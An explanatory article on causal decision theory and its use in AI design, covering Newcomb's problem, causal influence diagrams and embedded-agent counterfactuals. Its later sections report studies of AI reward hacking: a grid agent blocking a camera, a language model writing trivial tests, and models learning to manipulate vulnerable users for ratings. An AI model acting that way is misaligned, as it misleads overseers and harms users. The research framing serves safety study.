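# Causal decision theory's counterfactuals in AI agent design

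## Newcomb's problem and the Gibbard–Harper formula

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act that would cause the best expected results. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. The two theories agree in most everyday choices but differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969. The dispute also matters for AI design, because a program that selects actions by their expected results needs a rule for working out what those results would be.

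The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William L. Harper gave causal decision theory its classic statement in their 1978 paper "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility". They set out to base rational choice on statements of the form "if I did A, then C would happen", and to show where the resulting theory differs from one based on evidence. In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Harper recalls that the paper grew out of a long discussion at his house during a 1975 conference, and he gives Gibbard most of the credit.

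### Two kinds of expected utility

In this literature, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability, and the hard part is deciding which probability to use.

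In an example from *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (Fusco 2022), Calliope can bet a dollar, at even odds, that Otto will win his tennis match. Otto gains confidence when he sees her bet on him, so he has a 70% chance of winning if she bets and a 40% chance if she doesn't. She should take the bet, because at 70% it gains 40 cents on average. Her overall confidence that Otto will win is lower, because she seldom bets and thinks it only 20% likely that she will today. It is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 46%. At 46% the bet would lose eight cents on average, but that figure includes the cases where she doesn't bet, which are irrelevant to the bet's value.

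So the weight has to depend on the act, and there are two ways to make it do so. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent does A:

V(A) = Σ P(O given A) · V(O)

Here V(O) is the value of outcome O, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Gibbard and Harper use the probability of a counterfactual:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

The counterfactual A □→ O means "if I did A, then O would happen". It is true when O happens in the possible world most similar to the actual one among those where the agent does A. If the agent really does A, that world is the actual world.

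For Calliope the formulas agree, because her bet helps Otto win. They disagree in Fusco's other example. Adeimantus wants a jacket for Christmas, and houses full of the shop's catalogues are statistically more likely to have its jackets in them. He is deciding whether to buy some catalogues and leave them around the house. Suppose the jacket is worth 9 units to him and the catalogues cost 1. V is higher for buying the catalogues if they raise the probability of a jacket by more than one ninth. But Adeimantus believes that his mother has already bought the present. Coming across the catalogues would be evidence that he is getting the jacket, but putting them there himself doesn't affect what she bought, so U is higher for not buying them.

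Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that, for every available act, some definite outcome would follow. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong without this assumption. Suppose someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Both therefore get probability zero, and the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as refusing it. In 1981, David Lewis relaxed the assumption to require only that each act would be followed by definite *chances* of the outcomes, which values the bet at −$99.50.

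### One box or two

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

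| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat each dollar as one unit of utility. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Taking both is strong evidence that it is not:

V(both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

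EDT says to take one box, by a wide margin. For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Nothing the agent does now can put it there or take it away, so p is the right weight for both acts:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever p is, the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking only the opaque box, so the formula recommends taking both even to an agent who is almost sure that the opaque box is empty or almost sure that it is full.

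The argument depends on using the same p for both acts. Gibbard and Harper justify this with a test of causal independence. A state is independent of the choice between two acts when it would hold under either of them or under neither. In symbols, with M for "the million is there", the test requires that (one box □→ M) and (both □→ M) be true together or false together. When the test is met, the two counterfactuals have equal probability, which the derivation needs to establish the $1,000 advantage of taking both boxes.

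*What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (2009), whose co-author Benford worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. It also repeats Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

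Neal also answers the common complaint that the case is science fiction and can be ignored. With these sums of money, V is higher for taking one box, and the conflict arises, as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal describes in detail how someone could reach a useful accuracy today from statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age or education. The problem does require that the predictor fills the boxes before the agent has had ample time to think, and that nothing the agent knows privately gives a reason to expect the predictor to be better or worse than usual in this case.

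### Why one-boxers end up richer

If a thousand people face this predictor, those who take one box will average about $990,000 and those who take both will average about $11,000. One-boxers ask why, if taking both boxes is rational, the people who do it end up with less money.

Gibbard and Harper accept the figures but reply that the predictor pays people well for being disposed to choose irrationally, so irrational people end up richer. The averages compare people who were given different opportunities, because nearly every one-boxer faced a full box and nearly every two-boxer faced an empty one. Among people who faced a full box, those who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among people who faced an empty box.

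This defends two-boxing against the charge of inconsistency, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the theory, since calling one-boxers irrational assumes the point at issue. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that the two-boxer's aim has to be "to get more than I would if I took one box". It can't be to get the most money, because two-boxers expect to get $1,000 and believe that one-boxers get a million. The essay holds that an aim of this kind justifies an act only if it yields a further aim that can be stated without a "would". Suppose a businessman wants only to earn more than his rival would have earned in his place. If he thinks the rival would have made $1 million, he has a reason to turn down a deal worth $900,000, because he now has the plain aim of making more than a million. But that aim gives him no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one. A committed two-boxer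 believes that the opaque box is empty, so the resulting plain aim is to get more than nothing, which one-boxing, on all the evidence, also achieves.

The argument depends on its principle, which a causal theorist has little reason to accept. The claim that one-boxing would achieve the plain aim rests on what one should *expect* on learning of the choice, and Gibbard and Harper start by rejecting that as a basis for choosing. Lewis had already described the disagreement in these terms, saying that one-boxers decide by what will happen *if* they take one box, while two-boxers decide by what *would* happen if they did.

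### What would the predictor have done?

Another objection accepts the formula but disputes its inputs. Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, challenged Gibbard and Harper's claims about which counterfactuals are true and how probable they are. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a full version of the argument. The agent is confident that the predictor has guessed right, presumably because the predictor is reliable and would guess right in nearly all the situations close to this one. In the nearest world where the agent takes one box, the predictor has foreseen it and the million is there, while in the nearest world where the agent takes both, the predictor has foreseen that and the box is empty. By the rule for counterfactuals, "one box □→ M" is therefore true and "both □→ M" is false. The independence test fails, and with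 a perfectly reliable predictor the causal formula itself gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

Dorst concludes that counterfactual dependence is a bad test for causation, not that the choice causes the prediction. He supports this with a case that has no predictor. Suppose that today is my only chance ever to visit the zoo. If I go, it was true a year ago that I was one year away from going; if I stay at home, it was not. That past state depends counterfactually on my choice, but I plainly do not cause it.

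The usual reply is to stipulate that the theory does not use counterfactuals that run backwards, such as "if I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed earlier", even though ordinary English allows them. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues against two-boxing but grants that Gibbard and Harper may simply define □→ so that the past stays as it was. Under that definition, in the nearest world where a predicted two-boxer takes one box, the box is still empty and the predictor is mistaken. Gallow notes that later causal theorists explicitly stipulated that their counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. Lewis also required the states to be occurrences distinct from the choice itself. That seems to rule out the zoo example, since "being one year away from going" is partly a fact about going.

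The reply works, but it removes an advantage of the 1978 formula. The formula was attractive because an agent could ask the familiar question of what would happen if it took an action, and infer the causal facts from the answer. With the stipulation, the agent must already know what its choice influences in order to know which counterfactuals to use.

### Death in Damascus

Even with the past held fixed, the formula can give self-defeating advice. Gibbard and Harper's example is a story they knew from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because the appointment was in Aleppo. The example appears in the published paper, but the web page *Death in Damascus* points out that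 it is not in the draft that circulates freely online.

Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that he dies only if the book names the city he is in. Let q be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. Because the predictions are so good, q is also roughly his probability that Death will be waiting in Aleppo. Count survival as 1 and death as 0:

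U(Aleppo) = 1 − q

U(Damascus) = q

If he is 90% sure that he will flee, staying looks nine times as good as fleeing. As he becomes more inclined to stay, that probability falls, and once it drops below one half, fleeing to Aleppo looks better. Whatever he expects himself to do, the formula recommends the other option. Harper calls an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here.

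The only resting point is q = ½, where the cities look equally good. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proves that any smooth process of deliberation that keeps shifting belief towards the better-looking act will arrive there. It is less clear what the man should then do. Harper suggests that tossing a coin is the best he can do, since the book cannot predict the toss. In 2014 Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, objected that the coin might carry a small fee. At the resting point U is ½ for each city and ½ minus the fee for the coin, so CDT recommends refusing the coin, however small the fee. Yet people who pick a city nearly always die, while people who toss the coin die half the time. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, replies that at the resting point the man already estimates his chance of survival as one half for each option, so the fee would buy him nothing.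 Harper finds this reply strong enough that he considers no longer requiring ratifiability, a requirement he had long defended. He adds that against a perfect predictor he would still be unwilling to pick either city.

One repair to the theory has the agent judge each act with the beliefs he would hold after deciding on it, but this turns U into V. The philosopher Andy Egan proposed something close to this repair in 2007. As Fusco explains, the result that blocks it was already in Gibbard and Harper's paper. In any world where the agent does A, the most similar world where he does A is that same world, so A □→ O is true there exactly when O is. Therefore P(A □→ O given A) = P(O given A). With this change, the man in Damascus would pay for his coin, and in Newcomb's problem he would take one box.

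### Structural equations and interventions

Much recent work replaces "the most similar world" with an explicit causal model. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows how, starting from a case that Harper also discusses. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Sjölander writes one equation for each variable:

Lesion := f₁(ε₁)

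Smoking := f₂(Lesion, ε₂)

Cancer := f₃(Lesion, Smoking, ε₃)

Utility := f₄(Smoking, Cancer, ε₄)

The sign := means that the variables on the right cause the variable on the left. Each ε stands for all the influences that the model leaves out, and a full set of ε values describes one particular person. We can find out what would happen if someone did not smoke by deleting the equation for Smoking, replacing Smoking with "no" in the other equations, and solving for the remaining variables. This intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(Smoking = no), removes the lesion's influence on smoking but does not change whether the person has the lesion. Merely *observing* that someone does not smoke leaves all the equations in place, so the observer rightly infers that a lesion is less likely.

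EDT then maximises expected utility given A = a, while CDT maximises it given do(A = a). Sjölander describes the do-operator as similar in spirit to □→, and the model keeps Gibbard and Harper's rule that an intervention setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. The model also adds an answer to Dorst, because its equations specify in advance what stays fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not cause the prediction, so no intervention on the choice can alter the prediction. Someone can still dispute the model, but the disagreement is then about whether a particular causal arrow belongs in it.

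Sjölander also objects that philosophers keep declaring one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. For example, Joyce wrote that CDT gets Newcomb's problem right, while Levinstein and Soares wrote in 2020 that EDT does. Sjölander proposes measuring the average utility that would result if an intervention, such as an education policy, made everyone in a population follow a given theory. On this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT whenever people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends.

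Newcomb's problem can violate that last condition, since a predictor who examines people may detect how they reason. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts "both boxes" if everyone switched from EDT to CDT. Sjölander finds that CDT does better when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the two sums, here $1,000 to $1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor cannot detect the difference, CDT does better by $1,000. If the theory people use fully determines the forecast, EDT does better by $999,000.

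This mostly explains the dispute over riches. Intervening on the act favours taking two boxes, while intervening on the way of reasoning behind the act usually favours taking one, so each side has calculated something correctly. The measure doesn't settle which calculation an agent should use to choose. Under functional decision theory, a later rival to both CDT and EDT, the agent should use the one that intervenes on the reasoning.

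Neal argues that CDT always gives the right answer once we specify how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, CDT recommends taking both boxes. But Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. If that simulation is conscious, a deliberating agent cannot tell whether it is the person or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT recommends taking one box.

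## A content recommender that can change its users' opinions

Causal decision theory tells an agent which act to choose, and the same calculation can help an outsider predict the agent. If a system picks whatever would cause the best results, anyone who knows what causes what can work out which parts of the world it would gain by influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method for analysing the objectives that developers give to AI systems.

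One of their examples is a system that chooses a series of posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that change the user's opinions and so make the clicks easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already warned that a system that learns by maximising a reward "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", a remark quoted in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). If changing opinions brings in clicks, training for clicks can favour it, even if nobody programs the system to manipulate users.

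### Drawing the decision

Everitt and colleagues draw the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with three kinds of node and arrows that run from causes to effects. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, here the posts to show. A utility node stands for what the agent is rewarded for, here clicks. Structure nodes stand for the other relevant variables: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. An arrow into the decision node marks something the agent can observe before choosing, here its model of the user. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, and also through the user's later opinions.

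Each node except the decision has an equation, as in Sjölander's model of smoking and cancer. The decision gets its equation only when the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule that specifies what it does for each possible observation. Adding the policy turns the diagram and its equations into an ordinary causal model, which allows the same interventions as Sjölander's. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

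The method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) takes its types of node from Ronald Howard and James Matheson's influence diagrams, and its causal reading of the arrows from Judea Pearl. People traditionally used influence diagrams to make better decisions, but here they use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do. As in Gibbard and Harper's work, the question is what would happen under each available act.

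### What the agent would gain by controlling

In an older concept from decision analysis, a variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent's best achievable expected utility would be higher if it could also set X. As a guide to behaviour, this can overstate an agent's incentives. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to bring that about. Similarly, the recommender might do better if its users had started with different opinions, but it can't change those original opinions.

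Everitt and colleagues therefore define an *instrumental control incentive*, which counts only influence that runs through the agent's own decision. Suppose that the agent follows an optimal policy, and let d be some choice it could make. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and every optimal policy,

E[utility if X were as d would have left it] ≠ E[utility]

Here E means the expected value, given what the agent observes. On the left, only X responds to d, and everything else responds to the choice the policy actually makes. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because the answer to one "what if" question is used in another. For the recommender, the first question is what opinion the user would hold after seeing post d. The second is how many clicks the posts actually shown would get from a user with that opinion. No real user is in this position, but one can calculate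 the answer from the model's equations.

The graph alone shows whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when the arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility node. If no route leads from the decision to X, choosing d would leave X unchanged, and if none leads from X to utility, changing X would not affect utility, so in either case the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is a complete route, some set of equations creates the incentive, for example one in which each variable on the route copies the one before it. In the recommender's diagram, the user's later opinions lie on such a route, but the original opinions do not.

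### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Every user starts calm. Political posts inflame users, and neutral posts leave them calm. The probability of a click on each post is:

| | Calm user | Inflamed user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Political posts | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the system shows neutral posts, the user stays calm and the click rate is 0.5. If it shows political posts, the user becomes inflamed and the rate is 0.8, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

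We can test for the incentive by keeping the political posts but giving the user the opinion that neutral posts would have left. The user is then calm, and the click rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The whole advantage of political posts comes from changing the user. If the user stays calm, switching from neutral to political posts lowers the click rate by 0.1, and inflaming the user then raises it by 0.4.

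By contrast, the value of control over later opinions is zero, because the recommender can already produce the best combination in the table and would gain nothing from setting opinions directly. A designer who looked only for gains from extra power would therefore miss the manipulation.

However, an incentive in this sense doesn't always lead to manipulation. Suppose that inflamed users clicked political posts at a rate of only 0.45. Neutral posts would then be optimal, with a click rate of 0.5, and the user would stay calm. If neutral posts were shown to a user who held the opinion that political posts would have produced, the click rate would be 0.3. Because this differs from 0.5, the incentive is still present, even though the best policy leaves opinions alone. The definition establishes that influence over opinion matters to the reward, but the direction in which the system would push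 depends on the click rates.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for actual clicks. In the worked example, the model predicts a click rate of 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.4 for political ones when the user is calm, so neutral posts become optimal. The posts may still change opinions, but changed opinions no longer affect the reward. The actual click rate is lower under this design, at 0.5 instead of 0.8.

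The prediction has to describe the original user. If the developers train the predictor on people who have scrolled through a long feed, its forecasts will reflect opinions that the feed has changed, and the incentive can return. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on data from users who each saw only one post. They also warn about proxies, since an incentive to control one variable can lead to the same choices as an incentive to control another.

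Even a correct redesign leaves side effects. If calm users clicked political posts at a rate of 0.6, the redesigned system would show them political posts and inflame them, although it would gain nothing from their being inflamed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) state in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that removing an incentive to change a variable makes a system safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They generalise the redesign by training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a protected variable such as users' preferences. But they show that, beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't measure these effects separately, so developers have to rely on assumptions about how the variables interact.

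### Unfair grade predictions

The same diagrams can show which facts an optimal system will respond to. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends and that the school affects later grades, while gender affects neither. An accurate predictor will use the school, so changing an applicant's race could change the prediction by changing the school. Race therefore has a *response incentive*, meaning that every optimal policy responds to it, even though the system never observes it. Gender has none, because it adds no useful information.

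By one standard definition, a decision is unfair if changing a person's race would have changed it. A response incentive on race means that every optimal predictor is unfair in this sense. Hiding the high school from the system removes the incentive but also removes information that helps it predict. Critics object that the definition counts too many decisions as unfair, since race sometimes influences decisions through factors that a decision-maker may reasonably use.

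### Are the arrows real?

The graphical test finds possible incentives but doesn't measure their strength, and it assumes the causal graph is correct. Developers know some of the arrows because they decide what the system observes and what earns it reward, but they need evidence to know whether posts change people's opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* puts the number of users at nearly 5,000. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction, whereas an earlier study that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects.

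An incentive to change opinions exists only if the changed opinions also affect clicks. The X experiment doesn't show whether they do, because an algorithmic feed can also raise engagement by finding more appealing posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users. A browser extension showed some users fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and showed others more. On a 100-point scale, users who saw fewer felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, and users who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Neither intervention significantly affected how often people reposted or liked posts, so the experiment provides no evidence that the changed feelings increased engagement.

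The method also assumes that the agent optimises as CDT prescribes, ranking policies by what they would cause, and that a policy can affect the world only through the decision it produces. To include Newcomb's predictor, who examines how the agent chooses, the diagram needs a node for the policy itself. EDT would recommend the same posts as CDT in this example, because the recommender's choice depends only on its observations and independent chance, and so gives no evidence about the user beyond what it has observed.

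### Incentives in trained systems

Recent work tests whether removing an incentive from the diagram changes how a trained system behaves. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action looks for later steps. The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. They use the graphical test to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state and the current action's rewards. They describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of their method.

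In one experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that the MONA team released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
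|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA might have succeeded only because its agent never discovered that it could block the camera. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked it, and MONA training removed the behaviour. This supports the explanation based on incentives.

The approval in these runs came from a policy already known to solve the task properly. When Heath replaced that policy with learned classifiers, the best run again showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that can do very little has few opportunities to cheat.

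Farquhar and colleagues found a similar contrast in a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Over ten runs of each method, MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

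*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes a closer parallel to the recommender, in which language models were trained on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

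*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the agents themselves use the diagrams. A language model draws a causal influence diagram of its task and consults it before acting. On 4,050 test cases involving risky code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% of the time with this method and 30.8% with an existing safety prompt. This is evidence that the diagrams help as a prompt, but it does not test whether they correctly predict an agent's incentives.

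That prediction also depends on the agent having learned the goal shown in the diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show why training may not ensure this. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather, including sunshine, which its developers can't observe. One possible agent reports what it believes, while another reports whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both agents earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. A recommender trained on predicted clicks could have the same problem. If predicted and actual clicks always favoured the same posts during training, the system might have learned to pursue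 actual clicks, which it could increase by changing users' opinions.

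## A program that can prove what it will choose

A causal influence diagram treats the agent's decision as a node that could take any value. This is a simplification for a program, because its code determines what it will do. A program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will choose before it chooses. It then has to evaluate what would happen if it took an action that it has proved it will not take.

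*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty by comparing two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. The game turns his button presses into pictures on a screen, so he can compare what it would do for each sequence of presses. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her choice is one more fact about that world, and since she will make only one choice, it is unclear what it means to compare it with the choices she doesn't make.

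Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an *embedded agent*. They divide the study of such agents into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world bigger than itself), robust delegation (how it can create a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals), and subsystem alignment (how it can keep its own parts from working against it). The problem with counterfactuals falls under decision theory.

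### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but once the agent can predict its own choice, a general method of reasoning that leads it to do so is surprisingly hard to write down.

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. EDT weights each outcome O of taking the $10 by its probability given that act:

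P(O given $10) = P(O and $10) / P($10) = 0 / 0

This has no answer, so V is undefined for the $10 and the agent has nothing to compare the $5 with.

An agent might avoid the division by looking for logical proofs instead. Demski and Garrabrant consider two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
Agent A():
    look for a proof that
        (if A() = 5, then U() = x) and (if A() = 10, then U() = y)
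        for some x and y among 0, 5 and 10
    on finding one where x is greater than y, return 5
    if time runs out, return 10

Universe U():
    if A() is 5, return 5
    if A() is 10, return 10
```

The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 unless it finds one. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the rule looks safe.

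### A proof that makes itself true

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can also prove. So to show that P is provable, it is enough to prove this conditional.

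The argument also relies on the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So when X is false, the whole statement is true, whether or not Y is true.

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. A long enough search will then find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
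3. The universe pays $5, so the part of S about the $5 is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the part about the $10 is true automatically.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

S is true of these programs. The agent mistakenly treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when it is true only because the agent will not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a statement a *spurious counterfactual*. Searching longer does not correct this mistake, because it only gives the agent more time to find the proof.

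In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of this material, Demski explains that the argument favours the $5 because of how the agent's code is written, not because $5 is the smaller amount. The code acts on proofs that favour the $5 and takes the $10 only by default. If an agent instead acted on whichever proof it found first, its choice would depend on the order of its search. An agent that tried short proofs first would take the $10 here, because the real payoffs are so easy to prove. But if the universe program were harder to predict, the shortest proof could be spurious.

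### No possible world to consult

The example is also a problem for Gibbard and Harper's account, in which the truth of A □→ O depends on the most similar possible world where the agent does A. Logic determines what a program returns, just as it determines the sum of two numbers. If this program returns 5, there is no possible world where it returns 10.

By the usual convention, a counterfactual about an impossible act is true whatever comes after the "would". "If the agent took the $10, it would get $10" is then true, but it is also true that the agent would get $5 and that it would get nothing. Each counterfactual has probability 1, so the 1978 formula gives the $10 bill a value of 10 + 5 + 0 = $15. In Gallow's coin example, every relevant counterfactual was false and the formula gave zero. Here the formula overvalues an act because the agent cannot perform it, which makes every counterfactual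 about it true.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar fault in a method based on proofs. The method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. The paper applies it to a program whose entire code is "return Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The method can prove that this program never returns Medium. Because a false statement implies anything, it can then prove that "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If the method checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

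Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible condition a *counterpossible*. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask what would happen to internet security if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. Much of today's encryption would fail, and this would still seem a correct answer if someone proved that P does not equal NP. But by the rules of formal logic, every other consequence would then follow too. A better theory would have to specify which laws of logic fail when a program returns something other than what it actually returns, and which other facts change as a result. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no method for this that suited decision theory, and they were not sure the questions were meaningful.

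### Uncertainty about the hardware

Even if a program cannot return a different answer, the machine running it can malfunction. A realistic agent should therefore never be completely certain of its own behaviour, so P($10) is above zero and the agent can divide by it.

The result can still be unreasonable. Suppose that the agent takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that a damaged agent goes on to lose $1,000 (an invented figure). Taking the $10 is then evidence that a ray has struck, so V is $10 − $1,000 = −$990 for taking the $10 and $5 for taking the $5. The agent therefore takes the $5, which is why only a ray could make it take the $10. Soares and Fallenstein add that, supposing it takes the better option, such an agent would pay a large sum to have someone reset it.

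CDT avoids this mistake if it holds the past fixed, as later causal theorists stipulated. Taking a bill does not cause cosmic rays, so the small chance of damage is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and U is $5 higher for taking the $10 bill.

Uncertainty does not remove the spurious proof either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same argument for the case where it does.

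### Trying the other bill

A learning agent could instead test its beliefs by occasionally taking each action at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call *epsilon-exploration*. After enough similar choices, it would have seen that taking the $10 bill yields $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and ignore the results. One way to prevent such predictions is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

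By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would see no point in punishing a one-off. The agent would then learn that stealing is beneficial, but the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole whenever it was beneficial.

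In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant raises the practical problem that an exploring agent will sometimes do things it cannot undo, such as shutting itself off. He also argues that a designer who gives an agent a truly random source, and guarantees that the random bits affect only its action, has in effect built it a causal counterfactual. A randomised trial works in the same way, because chance determines who gets the treatment instead of the usual causes. In the guard's case, exploration therefore measures the effect of a theft while the interviewer's opinion stays fixed. CDT uses the same quantity, which is open to the objection that one-boxers raise in Newcomb's problem.

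### Defying the proof

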